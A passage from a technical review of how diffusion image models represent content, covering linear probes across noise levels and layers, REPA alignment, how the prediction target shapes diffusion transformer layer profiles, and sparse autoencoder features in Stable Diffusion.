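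*Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan, 2026) trained a U-Net on unlabelled pictures of plankton, whose species may differ only by a small spine or a faint internal band. It averaged each feature map over its locations, then fitted a linear classifier for every combination of timestep and decoder position, with 12 positions in all. Accuracy peaked very early, at timestep 25 out of 1,000, in a 16 × 16 layer with self-attention.

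The noise levels in these studies differ widely, as the weights from each model's usual schedule show:

| Study | Timestep | Weight of the image | Weight of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues, best step | 25 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Baranchuk and colleagues, lowest step used | 50 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Baranchuk and colleagues, highest step used | 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Linhardt and colleagues, end of the stable range | 400 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

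The order fits the averaging argument. Plankton species differ in details a few pixels wide, which a small amount of noise hides, while most of Linhardt's concepts describe a whole object. Zhan's probes showed a similar pattern and detected material best at the lowest noise.

A plausible reason for the peak is that noise changes the network's task. When there is almost no noise, the network can remove it by comparing neighbouring pixels, whatever the picture shows. With more noise, that no longer works, and the network needs information about what objects look like to predict the noise well. Adding noise would therefore lead to more useful computation but also hide more of the picture, and accuracy would peak where the two effects balance. The copy of Stable Diffusion that Stracke and colleagues fine-tuned for clean photographs fits this account, since it kept the useful computation without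 the damage from noise. But no study here tests the balance directly by changing the difficulty of denoising while keeping the amount of information fixed.

The training loss may move the peak too. Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues reduced the weight of nearly clean timesteps in training, by a factor of

$$w(t) = \frac{\min(\mathrm{SNR}(t),\, \gamma)}{\mathrm{SNR}(t)}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR}(t) = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

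At timestep 25, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 400. With $\gamma = 5$, a common choice, that timestep would count about 1% as much as a noisy one during training. The network uses the same weights at every noise level, so the best activations for a probe can come from a level that training barely emphasised.

The noise level can change which properties a probe can read, as well as how accurately it reads them. *Unleashing the Potential of the Semantic Latent Space in Diffusion Models* (2025) trained a separate network at each timestep to reconstruct clean photographs from the bottleneck activations, then applied these networks to hazy photographs. The activations represented different components of the picture, such as the scene and the haze, at different noise levels. One noise level may therefore not suit every probe, even at the same block.

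### Predicting the quality of an unfinished image

*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026) trained probes to predict from an early step whether a picture will turn out badly, so that generation of bad pictures can stop early, saving most of the computation. For Stable Diffusion 2, the probes took their input from the third of the four up-sampling blocks, where the outlines of large objects appeared early and changed little afterwards.

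All of these results come from generation, and the targets are scores that other networks give the finished picture. The researchers measured success by Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted ranking of pictures with the actual one. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a diffusion transformer:

| Share of generation completed | CLIPScore | Aesthetic score | BLIP image–text match | ImageReward |
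|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The signal appears between 5% and 20% of the way through generation, about when *Critical windows* found that gender becomes fixed in an older model. Continuing to 60% barely improved the correlations.

As a baseline, the researchers decoded the model's current estimate of the finished picture, $\hat x_0$, and scored it directly with BLIP. At 20%, the correlation was only 0.52. This baseline is fairer than Chen's decoded noisy latents, but it still favours the probe, because the probe was trained on unfinished pictures and BLIP was not.

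The probe is also far from linear. It has convolutions, self-attention and several further layers, and for most scores it also receives the prompt. Without the part of its training that aligns pictures with prompts, its correlation with ImageReward on FLUX.1 fell from 0.99 to 0.66. ImageReward depends on the prompt, and some prompts are harder than others, so part of a high correlation could come from recognising difficult prompts. The aesthetic score, which depends only on the picture, was harder to predict.

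Choosing between pictures made from the same prompt is a better test, because recognising a difficult prompt doesn't help with that choice. On GenEval, a standard set of prompts, keeping the pictures that the probe scored highest raised the average ImageReward from 1.07 to 1.53, so the probe must detect something about the individual picture.

After the researchers reduced each model's activations to 48 channels, a probe trained on one generator also worked on others. The probe trained on Stable Diffusion 2, which uses a U-Net, reached a correlation of 0.96 on FLUX.1, which uses a diffusion transformer. The probe trained on FLUX.1 reached 0.89 on Stable Diffusion 2.

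## Why middle layers of diffusion transformers are the most readable

In a U-Net, the most readable blocks are usually in the middle of the decoder, but they also differ from the other blocks in grid size and channel count. The blocks of a diffusion transformer all have the same shape, so any rise and fall in readability across layers must come from what the blocks compute.

### A profile with one peak

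*Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) fitted a linear classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes to each layer of SiT-XL/2, using activations averaged over all locations. SiT-XL/2 has 28 layers and the same architecture as Peebles and Xie's largest diffusion transformer, but is trained with flow matching. Accuracy rose until layer 20, then fell quickly. Even at its peak, it was far below what the same kind of probe achieves on DINOv2. An older diffusion transformer that predicts noise gave a similar curve.

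*LayerSync* (2025) reports the same shape for SiT-XL/2, using probes for both segmentation and classification. It also compares the activations of every pair of blocks and finds three groups. The first blocks handle local features, the middle blocks handle global features, and the last blocks convert the result back into a latent image.

The usual explanation is that early layers hold the rough layout, later layers add increasingly fine detail, and a probe does best at the layer whose level of detail suits its task. Yu and colleagues explained the fall in probe performance after the middle layers in a similar way, suggesting that the last layers have to shift to fine detail to produce the image.

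This explanation fits U-Nets well because their grids change size, and agrees with Baranchuk's results for large and small classes. But a diffusion transformer doesn't have to work in that order.

### Training a layer to match DINOv2

Yu and colleagues suspected that diffusion transformers train slowly because they have to discover good internal representations on their own. Their method, REPA (short for representation alignment), appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025 and supplies such a representation from outside. During training, DINOv2 processes the clean image while the generator processes a noisy version of it. An extra term in the loss rewards the generator when one chosen layer matches DINOv2 patch by patch:

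$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}} - \lambda\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{sim}\big(y_n,\, g(h_n)\big)\right]$$

Here $y_n$ is DINOv2's vector for patch $n$, $h_n$ is the generator's activation vector for the same patch, and "sim" is usually cosine similarity. A small network $g$, trained along with the generator, maps $h_n$ into DINOv2's vector space. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. DINOv2 stays frozen during training, and the generator runs without it afterward.

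REPA cut the FID of SiT-XL/2 at 400,000 training steps from 17.2 to 7.9. Without REPA, the model still had an FID of 8.3 after 7 million steps, so REPA made training more than 17 times as fast by this measure.

The choice of layer mattered. Yu and colleagues trained a 24-layer SiT for 400,000 steps with the alignment at different layers, then fitted a linear classifier to the aligned layer:

| Aligned layer | FID (lower is better) | Probe accuracy at that layer |
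|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | – |
| 6 | 10.3 | 66.2% |
| 8 | 10.0 | 68.1% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 68.6% |
| 12 | 11.2 | 69.4% |
| 14 | 11.6 | 70.0% |
| 16 | 12.1 | 71.1% |

Aligning a later layer made that layer more readable, but aligning one beyond layer 8 made the pictures worse. Yu and colleagues think that aligning an early layer leaves the remaining layers available for producing detail.

A high probe score on an aligned layer is weak evidence of what generators learn unaided, because the training rewarded it. The improvement in the pictures is more informative, since it suggests that a more useful representation in the early layers helps the generator, whatever its source. REPA's benefit doesn't come only from the extra data behind DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images. Aligning with a masked autoencoder that had seen only ImageNet still lowered the FID from 18.8 to 12.5.

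### What the network has to predict

*We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a diffusion model's layer profile depends on how the model was trained, above all on its prediction target, the quantity the network has to output. The coarse-to-fine account, by contrast, treats the profile as a fixed property of diffusion models.

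Let $t$ be the share of noise in the input, so that flow matching mixes the clean latent image $x_0$ and the noise $\epsilon$ as

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon.$$

The network can predict the noise $\epsilon$, the clean image $x_0$, or their difference $u = \epsilon - x_0$. Any one of these gives the other two. From a prediction of $u$, for example,

$$x_0 = x_t - t\,u \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon = x_t + (1-t)\,u.$$

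The three targets are therefore equivalent for the sampler, but they require the last layer to output different things. Meng and colleagues also trained models on targets in between:

$$a(\theta) = \cos\theta\;\epsilon - \sin\theta\; x_0$$

At 0° this is pure noise, at 45° it is the difference (apart from scale), and at 90° it is the clean image with its sign reversed.

Changing the target normally also changes the loss. The squared error in the noise equals the squared error in the clean image multiplied by the signal-to-noise ratio, so training a model to predict noise puts more weight on nearly clean inputs. To separate the two effects, Meng and colleagues converted every loss into an error in the clean image and applied the same weighting to all models. They did this with three weightings, which emphasised clean inputs, noisy inputs or neither. All the models had nearly the same architecture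 as SiT-XL/2 and were trained on ImageNet for 200,000 steps.

The main test was semantic correspondence. Given a point in one photograph, such as a cat's left ear, it finds the location in a second photograph whose activation vector has the highest cosine similarity to that point's. A match counts as correct if it lies within a tenth of the image size of the true point. Unlike a usual probe, the test has no fitted parameters, so it can detect only what is visible in the unmodified activations. The inputs mixed image and noise, with the image weighted about 19 times as heavily. Other noise levels raised or lowered the curve of accuracy across layers but hardly changed its shape.

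### Preparation

Meng and colleagues divide the layer profile into three phases. The division relies on the residual stream, the running activation vector at each location of a transformer. Each block adds to this vector instead of replacing it. It first adds the output of an attention layer, then the output of an MLP, a small network that processes each location separately.

Correspondence is still poor in the first phase, preparation. Meng and colleagues propose that the early layers split the input into a clean-image part and a noise part and store them in different directions of the residual stream for later use.

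To test this, they took a model that predicts the difference and set some of these outputs to zero:

| Outputs set to zero | Prediction loss | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3852 | – |
| Attention, preparation phase | 0.3863 | – |
| MLPs, preparation phase | 0.4176 | Improves |
| MLPs, same number of layers in the rising phase | 0.4255 | Falls |

Removing the early MLP outputs raised the loss by 8%, so the network uses them, but removing them also improved correspondence. These outputs evidently contribute little to the representation that correspondence detects, and interfere when the test compares whole vectors.

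Meng and colleagues conclude that the final layers are the ones that use the early outputs. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it shows that something after the preparation phase depends on those outputs, and that correspondence doesn't, but not which layers use them. Restoring the missing outputs just before the final phase would be a more direct test.

They also needed a way to define where preparation ends, because rescaling the activations shifts the correspondence curve. They removed the clean-image directions from each MLP's output while disturbing the noise part as little as possible, then measured how well a linear fit could still recover the clean image. A lower $R^2$ indicates better separation. They defined the end of preparation as the last layer before the remaining $R^2$ drops below 0.1. The threshold is arbitrary, but the measure gave almost the same result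 after rescaling and at different noise levels.

### Rise

In the second phase, the network builds an abstract representation of the clean image, which Meng and colleagues call $x_s$. Unlike $x_s$, $x_0$ is only a compressed version of the pixels. Colour values are a poor way to match one cat's ear to another's, because the cats may have different fur. DINOv2's vectors for the two ears, however, are similar.

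Linear regression was used to predict three things from each layer: the latent image $x_0$, the activations at the layer where correspondence peaks, and DINOv2's features. The fit to $x_0$ improved steadily through the network. The fit to DINOv2's features peaked at about the same layer as correspondence. This result is more informative than the fit to the peak layer's activations, because layers near the peak will predict those activations well anyway.

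The steady improvement for $x_0$ is also what the coarse-to-fine account would lead one to expect, since $x_0$ contains the fine detail.

### Descent

In the third phase, the network combines the abstract representation with the stored clean-image and noise parts to produce its target, and adds the result to the residual stream. Performance on the correspondence task then falls. On the coarse-to-fine account, this is because the representation has become too detailed for the task. Meng and colleagues argue that much of the abstract representation remains, but a new, stronger signal obscures it.

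A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the vectors for two matching ears share a concept part of length 1, and each also has a part of length $r$ that encodes the prediction target. If the two target parts are unrelated to each other and at right angles to the concept, the cosine similarity of the two vectors is

$$\frac{1}{1+r^2}.$$

The similarity of the two ears is 0.8 when $r = 0.5$ and 0.1 when $r = 3$. A wrong location may share nothing of the concept but have a target part whose cosine with the ear's is 0.2. At $r = 3$, its similarity to the ear is 0.18, so the test picks the wrong location even though the concept part hasn't changed. A linear layer that removes the target's directions would restore the similarity of the two ears to 1.

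Meng and colleagues therefore added one linear convolutional layer before the comparison and trained it for 500 steps. Correspondence improved at every layer, but most in the descent phase, where the added layer recovered much of the loss. Two other linear transformations had a similar effect. One evened out the variance across directions, and the other mapped each layer's activations onto those of the peak layer. So the fall reflects, at least in part, how the network encodes the concept, and a low score at layer 25 doesn't mean that the concept has gone.

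Other large signals can hide a concept from this kind of test. Meng, Zhang and colleagues found that a typical channel of a diffusion transformer had a scale of about 7, while the four largest ranged from 283 to 556. A few such channels can dominate the cosine similarity. Damping them raised the correspondence score from 34.7% to 36.3%.

Hidden concepts can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Yu and colleagues fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer, which can learn to ignore an added signal that lies in other directions, yet accuracy still dropped after layer 20. Either the later blocks overwrite some of the class information, or they encode it in a way that a linear classifier can't read. Meng and colleagues accept that a change from coarse to fine may happen alongside the effect they describe.

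### How the target moves the curve

If the early layers store what the final layers will need, a target that mixes image and noise should require more preparation than a pure one. As predicted, the preparation phase in the experiments was longest for targets near the difference between image and noise, and it shortened roughly symmetrically towards pure noise or the pure clean image.

Meng and colleagues consider two reasons. The target itself may decide what the network stores, so that a noise-predicting model stores mostly noise. Or the noise level may decide it, because a very noisy input already shows the noise plainly and only the clean image needs extracting. They tested this by replacing either the clean-image part or the noise part of the early MLP outputs with random values of the same mean and variance. These are the average losses over three random seeds:

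| Model predicts | Input | Unaltered | Clean-image part replaced | Noise part replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | Mostly image | 0.0732 | 0.1805 | 0.1831 |
| Noise | Mostly image | 0.3960 | 0.6188 | 0.6276 |
| Clean image | Mostly noise | 0.3348 | 0.8375 | 0.7709 |
| Noise | Mostly noise | 0.0626 | 0.2298 | 0.2384 |

If the target determines which part matters more, losing the clean-image part should do more harm to the clean-image model, and losing the noise part should do more harm to the noise model. This holds in every row but the first. If the noise level determines it, losing the noise part should do more harm when the input is mostly image, and losing the clean-image part should do more harm when the input is mostly noise. This holds in every row but the last. The two replacements differ by more than 4% only in the third row. Meng and colleagues conclude that both reasons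 may contribute. The clearest result in the table is that both models depend on both parts.

### How loss weighting can flatten it

The choice of loss weighting can make the peak almost disappear. When a noise-predicting model was trained mainly on noisy inputs, its curve became much lower and flatter. Meng and colleagues explain that predicting noise is too easy when the input is nearly all noise, because the network can almost copy its input and can do so with little information about what the picture shows. With the neutral weighting or an emphasis on clean inputs, noise prediction gave the usual curve.

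Weighting also changed the length of the preparation phase. A model at 60°, whose target contains more image than noise, had a shorter phase when training emphasised clean inputs, which make that target easier to predict.

Under the neutral weighting, the noise-predicting model had a normal peak but the clean-image model did not, which doesn't fit the symmetrical picture. Meng and colleagues suspected a scaling constant from the original Stable Diffusion, which makes ImageNet's latent images slightly weaker than the noise. They retrained the models with a corrected constant, but the asymmetry remained, and they have no explanation for it.

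Models with flattened curves didn't always produce worse images. The clean-image model with the neutral weighting had the lowest FID of the six models, 60.55, though its curve had no peak. The noise-predicting model with the flattened curve had the highest, 82.71, but emphasising noisy inputs also gave the clean-image model its worst FID. REPA shows that a better internal representation can help a generator. These results suggest that a generator can also work without a representation that correspondence detects, at least early in training.

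### Predicting where REPA works best

In the original REPA experiments, the best layer to align was early, well before the peak. Meng and colleagues noticed that this layer was near the border between preparation and rise, and used this to predict the best layer for a new model.

They chose the 60° model, whose preparation phase ended at layer 9 after 200,000 steps. Aligning at layer 9 was almost the best choice. But the preparation phase shortens during training, so a layer that is right at the end may be too early at the start. They therefore moved the alignment to follow the measured end of this phase, starting at layer 13 and switching to layer 11 at 30,000 steps, layer 10 at 40,000 and layer 9 at 50,000.

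| Position of the alignment | FID after 100,000 steps | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 throughout | 13.4 | 116.6 |
| Layer 11 throughout | 12.31 | 125.63 |
| Moving from layer 13 to layer 9 | 11.43 | 133.2 |
| Moving in the opposite direction | 12.33 | 124.34 |

The moving alignment did better than alignment at any fixed layer Meng and colleagues tried. Reversing the schedule removed the advantage, so movement alone doesn't explain it. They took the schedule from their measurements instead of tuning it, so the result is a fair test of the prediction. The differences are small, though, and each FID comes from 10,000 generated images. The test also supports the position of the border more than the account of what happens on either side of it, because a purely practical rule of aligning at the layer where correspondence starts to rise would have led to much the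 same schedule.

### The burden of carrying noise

*Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, Kou and colleagues, September 2026) reaches a related conclusion from a different problem. Diffusion transformers that work directly on large patches of pixels succeed when they predict the clean image and fail when they predict the noise or the difference between the two. The paper explains this by what the residual stream has to carry.

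The best possible prediction of the difference is

$$\hat u = \frac{x_t - \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]}{t},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]$ is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy input. The formula contains $x_t$ itself. A network that predicts $u$ must therefore carry the noisy input, in full detail, through every layer to the output. A network that predicts the clean image only has to deliver the average, and the sampler puts $x_t$ back in afterwards. Liang and colleagues call the need to preserve such information "residual-stream burden". They argue that it interferes with learning, because every layer has to compute on activations full of noise.

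They estimate the burden from the target's variance. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels has 768 colour values, but clean patches are so smooth that 8 directions account for 90% of their variance. Accounting for 90% of the difference's variance takes 668 directions.

Three experiments support the account. In the first, Liang and colleagues rescaled the clean patches so that every direction had equal variance. This rescaling is reversible, yet it raised the FID of the clean-image model from 10.19 to 132.95. In the second, they made the residual stream four times as wide while keeping the attention layers and MLPs the same size. The FID of the difference-predicting model fell from 139.83 to 25.36, while that of the clean-image model fell only from 10.19 to 9.78. In the third, they gave the difference-predicting model a direct path from input to output, with a learned strength that started at zero, and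 its FID fell to 9.99. The difference-predicting model apparently needed either a wider residual stream to carry the noise or a path that let the noise bypass the network.

### What the probes found

Liang and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers for the ImageNet classes to each layer of 12-block models. They averaged the activations over all locations, as Yu's group had done. These are the results after block 11, the last position they measured, with equal shares of image and noise in the input:

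| The model works on | Target | Probe accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Clean image | 27.54% | 10.19 |
| Pixels | Difference | 4.56% | 139.83 |
| Pixels, with a wider, divided stream | Difference | 27.81% | 8.07 |
| DINOv2 features | Clean image | 80.09% | 5.50 |
| DINOv2 features | Difference | 81.07% | 16.56 |

In the third model, the residual stream has 16 separate parts, each carrying the noise for one small piece of the patch. The model predicts the difference but is as readable as the clean-image model. This agrees well with the idea that noise crowds out the class information when it doesn't have separate parts of the stream to itself.

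The contrast in the table between 81.07% and 4.56% is easy to misread. Both models predict the difference, but the one that scored 81.07% generates DINOv2 features instead of pixels, and a separate network turns those features into a picture. As a control, Liang and colleagues fitted the same classifier to the noisy DINOv2 features before they entered the generator, and it scored 80.49%. The generator therefore preserved the class information but added almost none. Noise does little harm here because averaging over 256 locations shrinks it to a sixteenth.

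It takes 651 directions to account for 90% of the variance in the difference target for DINOv2 features, compared with 668 for pixels, so the network has nearly as much to carry to its output. But a network that carries DINOv2 features to its output also carries the class, even if it carries noise as well. The fair comparison for the effect of the target itself is between the first two rows, 27.54% and 4.56%.

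The peak appears in these models too. With pixels, the best layer reached 35.05% in the clean-image model and 6.80% in the difference-predicting model, so both had declined by block 11.

### Long skip connections

Meng's other group had the same suspicion about noise but tested a different remedy. A U-Net's shortcuts can take noise from the early layers directly to the late ones, and most diffusion transformers have no such shortcuts. Meng, Zhang and colleagues trained two noise-predicting diffusion transformers on ImageNet from scratch, one of them with long skip connections between its first and second halves. They also stopped a second copy of that model early, when its pictures were about as good as those of the ordinary one:

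| Model | FID | Correspondence | Horse parts (mean IoU) | Scene depth (within 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skips, 400,000 steps | 20.87 | 34.68% | 30.35% | 70% |
| Skips, 400,000 steps | 14.39 | 41.10% | 36.32% | 74% |
| Skips, 100,000 steps | 21.67 | 38.85% | 35.24% | 73% |

The early-stopped model was still more readable, so better generation alone doesn't explain the gain. Mutual information estimates also suggested that, with skip connections, the middle layers held less information about the noise and more about the clean image. The scene depth results are weaker evidence about the original activations because they come from fine-tuning the whole network.

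With skip connections, the layer profile also tended to have two peaks with a shallow dip between them. When the researchers connected the layers off-centre, the second peak moved too. This suggests that the single peak comes partly from sending everything through one stream.

Skip connections should matter less to a model that predicts the clean image, because it doesn't need to carry noise through to its output. In tests on pixels, they barely helped such a model, raising correspondence from 14.49% to 14.87%. They also helped a difference-predicting model only slightly, from 33.65% to 34.91%, even though that model does need the noise. Both tests used a gentler kind of skip connection that starts at zero strength, so the results don't establish how much the prediction target matters.

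### Where the explanations agree

Meng and colleagues and Liang and colleagues agree on the main point, that whatever the network's target requires competes with the readable representation in the residual stream. One of Liang's measurements also closely fits the descent phase, showing that noise returns to the stream at the end only if the network has to output it. For the same image with different random noise, the variance of the activations in the difference-predicting pixel model fell through most of the network, then more than doubled between blocks 10 and 12, from 0.039 to 0.085. In the clean-image model it kept falling, from 0.043 to 0.015.

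Liang's and Meng's results differ on which prediction target gives the most readable layers. Predicting the clean image was by far the best target in Liang's pixel models, but in Meng's latent models it was the target that lost its readability peak under the neutral weighting.

Token size may account for this. A pixel patch in Liang's models has 768 values, and the residual stream is also 768 wide, so the noise can fill it. A token in an ordinary latent diffusion transformer has only 16 values in a stream 1,152 wide, which leaves plenty of room for the noise, so lack of space is unlikely to limit readability there. The noise can still disturb a cosine comparison, even when the stream has room for it. No one has yet tested this explanation by varying the token size and the target together while measuring both correspondence and linear probes.

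### Larger models

Meng and colleagues state that their results come from DiT- and SiT-style models, and that there is a gap between these and larger models such as FLUX or Qwen-Image. The larger models take prompts instead of class labels, and many use joint attention.

The available evidence on large models doesn't test the three phases. When Meng, Zhang and colleagues searched FLUX.1 for the best activations, they chose layers 25 to 29, which are near the middle if the numbering runs through all 57 blocks. FLUX.1, which has no long skips, scored 72.6% on training-free correspondence, against 65.7% for the best U-Net they tested. On horse parts it scored 61.6%, slightly below Stable Diffusion XL's 63.2%, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 51.7%. These models differ in size and training data as well as architecture, so the lack of skips can't be the only factor.

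*MMDiff* (Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht, 2026) trained decoders on a frozen FLUX.1 to produce segmentations and depth maps along with the image. The decoders combined activations from four layers spread across the last 38 blocks, at four noise levels. Activation size grew steadily across those blocks, as expected if each block adds to the stream. But because the decoders have about 36 million parameters and use all four layers together, we can't tell from their scores which layer was the most readable.

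## Finding concepts without labelled examples

A supervised probe finds only the concepts in its labels, so researchers can't use one to discover concepts they haven't thought of. A probe trained to find noses, for example, doesn't show how the generator represents shadows. Clustering recovered some face parts from StyleGAN2 without labels, but it assigns each location to exactly one group, so it can't represent a location on a red velvet sofa as sofa, red and velvet at once.

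A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a generator's activation vectors by adding up a few directions from a long list. It is unrelated to the autoencoder that compresses images for Stable Diffusion. The list is called a dictionary, and each direction in it is a feature. The method assumes that concepts share channels, which is called superposition, and that only a few concepts are present at any one location.

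### From an activation vector to a few features

Let $h$ be an activation vector with $c$ channels, and let the dictionary have $n$ features. Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Revelio*, use this form:

$$a = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b$$

The encoder, on the left, subtracts a learned offset $b$ from the vector and computes $n$ weighted sums of the result. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each remaining number by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$, which involves no labels. Each row of the encoder works like a linear probe with a cut-off, but no one chooses in advance which concept it detects.

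For a small example, take two channels, four features and $k = 1$. The activation vector is (1.5, 1.8) and the offset is (0.2, 0.2), which leaves (1.3, 1.6). Suppose the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and adds no constants:

| Feature | Direction | Weighted sum | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.30 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.60 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 4 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.08 | 0 |

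The decoder returns 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8) plus the offset, or about (1.44, 1.85), with a squared error of 0.006. One feature accounts for nearly the whole vector, although both channels are active and neither corresponds to that feature alone.

*Position* (2025) describes an older sparsity rule, which adds a penalty on the sum of the activations to the loss instead of using TopK. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) uses another rule, BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of vectors, so a complicated location can use more features than a plain one.

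TopK has a side effect. A feature that never makes the top $k$ never gets trained, and a dictionary can fill up with such dead features. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, counter this with a second term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e - \hat e \rVert^2, \qquad e = h - \hat h$$

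Here $\hat e$ is a reconstruction of the remaining error $e$ from features that have long been inactive, which gives those features a training signal.

Their dictionaries for Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 5,120 features for 1,280 channels, with at most 20 active at a time. On activations computed with the prompt, they left 35% to 55% of the variance unexplained, depending on the block and the denoising step. A concept in the unexplained variance would not appear in the dictionary.

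### Breeds and shapes in Stable Diffusion

Kim and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for different layers and noise levels of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They added noise to photographs, ran the network with an empty prompt and averaged each feature map over its locations. Then they took the ten photographs that activated a feature most and measured how much their class labels varied. A low spread should mean that the feature responds to one class. These are the averages over 1,000 features at timestep 25, with pets labelled by breed:

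| U-Net layer | Pets | Caltech-101 objects | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| First up-sampling block | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Second up-sampling block | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.3 |
| Third up-sampling block | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

For pets, the second up-sampling block has the purest features, including some that respond to Persian cats or Newfoundland dogs. Features in the bottleneck group animals by pose or position, such as dogs in profile. For the broader categories of Caltech-101 and ImageNet, the bottleneck does best, perhaps because an outline is enough to tell a sailing ship from an elephant.

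The pet scores are weaker than they look. They are standard deviations of class numbers, but these numbers are only labels, and breed 3 is no closer to breed 4 than to breed 30. With 37 breeds in the collection, ten photographs picked at random would score about 10. The best layer's score of 8.59 is only modestly better, which suggests that most of its features are not specific to a breed, even if the best examples are.

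To check the dictionaries, Kim and colleagues trained a small convolutional classifier on activations from the same layers. Its results matched the dictionaries' for pets, with an accuracy of 88.6% at the second up-sampling block and 70.0% at the bottleneck. The results differed for Caltech-101, where the second up-sampling block still gave the classifier its best accuracy, though by a smaller margin. The classifier could use spatial detail because it received whole feature maps, while the dictionary received only averages. A class can also be easy to identify from several features together even if no single feature matches it.

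The two methods gave more similar results for noise level. Pets were easiest to detect at timestep 25 and Caltech-101 objects at around 200, which fits the earlier evidence that fine detail disappears at lower noise levels than large shapes. In a diffusion transformer, the middle of the network was again best. Of the five blocks tested between 6 and 22, block 14 had the purest pet features, and the classifier also did better there than at block 10.

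### Layout at the first denoising step

Chen's clearest early result came a third of the way through generation. Tinaz and colleagues looked at the first denoising step, when the input is pure noise, and searched for specific objects, not just whatever stands out.

They trained separate dictionaries for the start, middle and end of a 50-step run, each on activations from 200,000 prompts. To find out what the features meant, they generated pictures from another 40,000 prompts and used existing networks to name and outline the objects. They gave a feature an object's name if the feature's active region overlapped the object's outline with an IoU above 0.5. Most named features had several names, so the researchers converted the names to vectors with Word2Vec, which gives related words similar vectors, and averaged the vectors for each feature.

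For a new picture, the method combines the word vectors of the most active features at each location, producing a map of meanings. To locate "church", it marks every location whose combined vector is close enough to the vector for "church".

Across 5,000 test prompts, the outlines predicted from the bottleneck at the first step had a mean IoU of about 0.26 with those in the finished picture, even though the model's current guess at the picture still showed nothing recognisable. Accuracy rose until the middle of the run and then levelled off, partly because the machine-made labels were by then often worse than the predictions.

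An IoU of 0.26 is low, and it is hard to judge without a baseline, since marking the entire frame would score as much for any object that fills 26% of it. Tinaz and colleagues also scored only objects that appeared in the finished picture, so their method had to predict where an object would be, but not whether it would appear. The published examples do show outlines in roughly the right places. Ban's experiments with starting noise give a reason to expect this, because the noise favours some positions over others.

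### Moving objects early and changing style later

Interventions give firmer evidence. To force an object into one quarter of the picture, the researchers added the object's features there and subtracted them everywhere else. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is what the block adds to the activations at one location, $S$ is the chosen quarter, $C$ is the set of features for the object and $f_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, the edited version is

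$$\tilde\Delta_{ij} = \begin{cases} \Delta_{ij} + \beta \sum_{m \in C} f_m & \text{inside } S \\ \Delta_{ij} - \sum_{m \in C} f_m & \text{outside } S \end{cases}$$

with $\beta$ setting the strength. They added directions to the original activations instead of using the decoder's output, because the decoder's errors would have changed the picture too.

To edit style, they added a single feature, such as one for cartoons, at every location. They counted an edit as a success if CLIP scored the new picture as closer to the style than the original was. The last column measures how different the style-edited pictures look from the originals, with 0 for identical pictures.

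| Stage of generation | Object in the requested quarter | Style edit succeeds | Visible change from style edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Chance is 25% for the first column. Objects can therefore be moved early on, but hardly at all after that. An early style edit rearranges the picture without giving it the style, while a late one changes only minor textures. The success rates for style look high because any increase counts as a success, so an edit with no systematic effect would succeed about half the time. The average increase separates the stages better. It was 0.021 in the middle stage and 0.006 to 0.007 in the early and late stages.

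The strength of the layout edits also varied, from 4,000 early in generation to 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so some of the early edits' advantage may come from their greater strength. But an early edit also has more steps left to take effect, and Chen's edits with supervised probes could not move an object late in generation either.

### What different blocks contribute

SDXL Turbo, a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL, can make a picture in one step, so researchers can compare its layers without also comparing steps. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on the four of the model's 11 transformer blocks whose removal changed the picture most. Each dictionary describes what its block adds to the activations.

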